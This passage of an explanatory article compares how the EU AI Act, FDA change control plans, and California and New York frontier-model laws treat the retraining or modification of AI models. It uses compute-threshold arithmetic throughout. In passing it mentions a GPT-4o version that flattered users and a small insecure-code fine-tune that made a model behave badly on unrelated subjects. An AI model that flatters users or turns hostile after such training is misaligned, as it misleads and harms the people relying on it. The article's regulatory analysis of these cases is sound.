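The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. (An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.)

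Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model remains the same model when its provider retrains it. The model's life begins with its main pretraining run and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. On this view, the flattering GPT-4o and the version that replaced it were one model. Two products with different names are also one model if a company trained both from the same base.

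Retraining a model doesn't restart the provider's duties, which last as long as the model does. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, including before key decisions, so it can't rely on an old assessment after retraining.

An outsider who retrains the model is treated differently. The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines offer a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of operations used in training:

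$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25. A fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations is 0.02 per cent of the original training and falls below the threshold by a factor of about 1,700.

Even 10^22 operations is a lot of training for a customer. For many large models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, would need about 5 × 10^25 operations. If the insurer's 3,000 letters contain 3 million tokens, training on them once takes 6 × 500 billion × 3 million, or 9 × 10^18 operations. The threshold of one third of the original compute is nearly two million times higher. To reach it, the insurer would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original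 developer used.

Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into the original model. If they can't estimate it either, they use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. As a result, someone who knows that the model above took 5 × 10^25 operations may use five times as much compute before becoming a provider as someone who relies on the fixed threshold.

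According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the paperwork for anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model covers only the modification and the data used for it. Anyone who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model this way must also assess and reduce that risk.

Composer may be one of the few models that already exceed the threshold. Cursor says that its base model, Kimi, accounts for only a quarter of the total compute. If so, the later training used three times the original compute, which is nine times the threshold. The real margin is probably smaller, because for models without systemic risk only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights counts, and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate the answers to be scored. Composer would still exceed the threshold if more than a ninth of the later training compute counted.

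The European Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. When the insurer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, it doesn't hold the variant's weights, so the variant may legally remain the original developer's.

### Why the line depends on compute

Thousands of companies adapt models, and most cannot measure how far the result differs from the original, but they can usually estimate how much compute they used. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to calculate. It set a relative threshold so that people who adapt small models are not treated more harshly than those who adapt large ones, since the same training data takes more compute on a larger model.

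The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. It expects that anyone who retrains a model with a third of its original compute will have changed it significantly, and that the original provider couldn't have foreseen the resulting risk. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the threshold misses small fine-tunes, such as the one on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, that can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The original developer could hardly have foreseen that, because the finding surprised the whole field.

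But a much lower threshold would be a poor solution. Most customers who train a model on a few thousand letters do no harm, and a threshold low enough to cover the insecure-code model would cover nearly all of them. They would then have to publish summaries of their training data, which would do little to show whether their chatbots had become hostile.

Measuring behaviour would be more relevant than applying the compute rule. The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined two ways to do this. One compares the original and modified models directly, either by their overall abilities or by their answers to individual questions. The other uses indirect measures based on how someone altered the model. The results could inform a decision about whether a modified model is new. Such a test would miss any change that its questions didn't cover, but it could be a second check on the fine-tunes that the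 compute rule ignores.

Editing a prompt, building a new harness or changing the serving code involves no training, so none of these can cross the compute threshold, however much they change the model's answers. The threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. A provider of a systemic-risk model should probably reassess the risk when it gives the model powerful new tools, because the Commission lists expected tool use as relevant to a model's capabilities. An outsider who builds the same harness has no such duty under these rules, unless the product falls into a high-risk category.

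### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience than any AI regulator with software that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The rule covers ordinary code as well as trained weights, so editing a prompt inside a medical device could also require a new submission.

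In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main law on medical devices, which lets manufacturers get some changes authorised in advance. They do this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Under the agency's guidance of December 2024, a plan for AI software should have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will reach all devices or only some.
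- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost three years before the new law, and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan.

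Suppose that a plan for software of this kind allows retraining on images from new ultrasound machines. (The details here are invented.) The manufacturer has to keep a set of test images that it never uses for training, and cardiologists must judge at least 90 per cent of the results good enough for a diagnosis. The plan requires the lower end of the 95 per cent margin of error to be above that figure. If the retrained model succeeds on 92 per cent of 500 test cases, the margin is

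$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500}} \approx 0.024$$

The lower end is 89.6 per cent, so the manufacturer can't release the update. With the same success rate on 1,000 cases, the lower end would be 90.3 per cent and the manufacturer could release it without a new submission.

The plan covers only the heart, so the manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA if it wanted the software to guide lung scans as well. It would generally also need a new submission to change the plan itself, which prevents it from lowering the 90 per cent requirement on its own after a disappointing result.

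The FDA's approach handles retraining better than a compute threshold does, because it depends on what the change does to the device. That approach works because a device has a narrow purpose. Cardiologists can agree on what a good heart image looks like, and the manufacturer can test for it. A general chatbot has no agreed set of correct answers, and a plan for GPT-4o written in early 2025 would probably have left out tests for flattery, as OpenAI's own testing did.

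### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model in the earlier example, at 5 × 10^25, would not be covered. But later training counts towards the total, so if the developer added 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model without a new pretraining run.

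The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

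Under SB 53, each of these large developers decides how much modification is substantial and must explain its criteria in a published safety framework. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but it can still choose a convenient definition when it writes the framework. One company could count new tools and system prompts, while another counts only new weights. Neither would be likely to count a change that made a model more flattering, since the frameworks deal with catastrophes.

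Customers who fine-tune a frontier model generally have no duties under SB 53, because the law counts them as frontier developers only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. The insurer therefore has no such duties in California, just as it has none in the EU.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it to resemble California's law, and it appears to require a new report in the same circumstances. But developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could eventually press them to explain why an update wasn't substantial.
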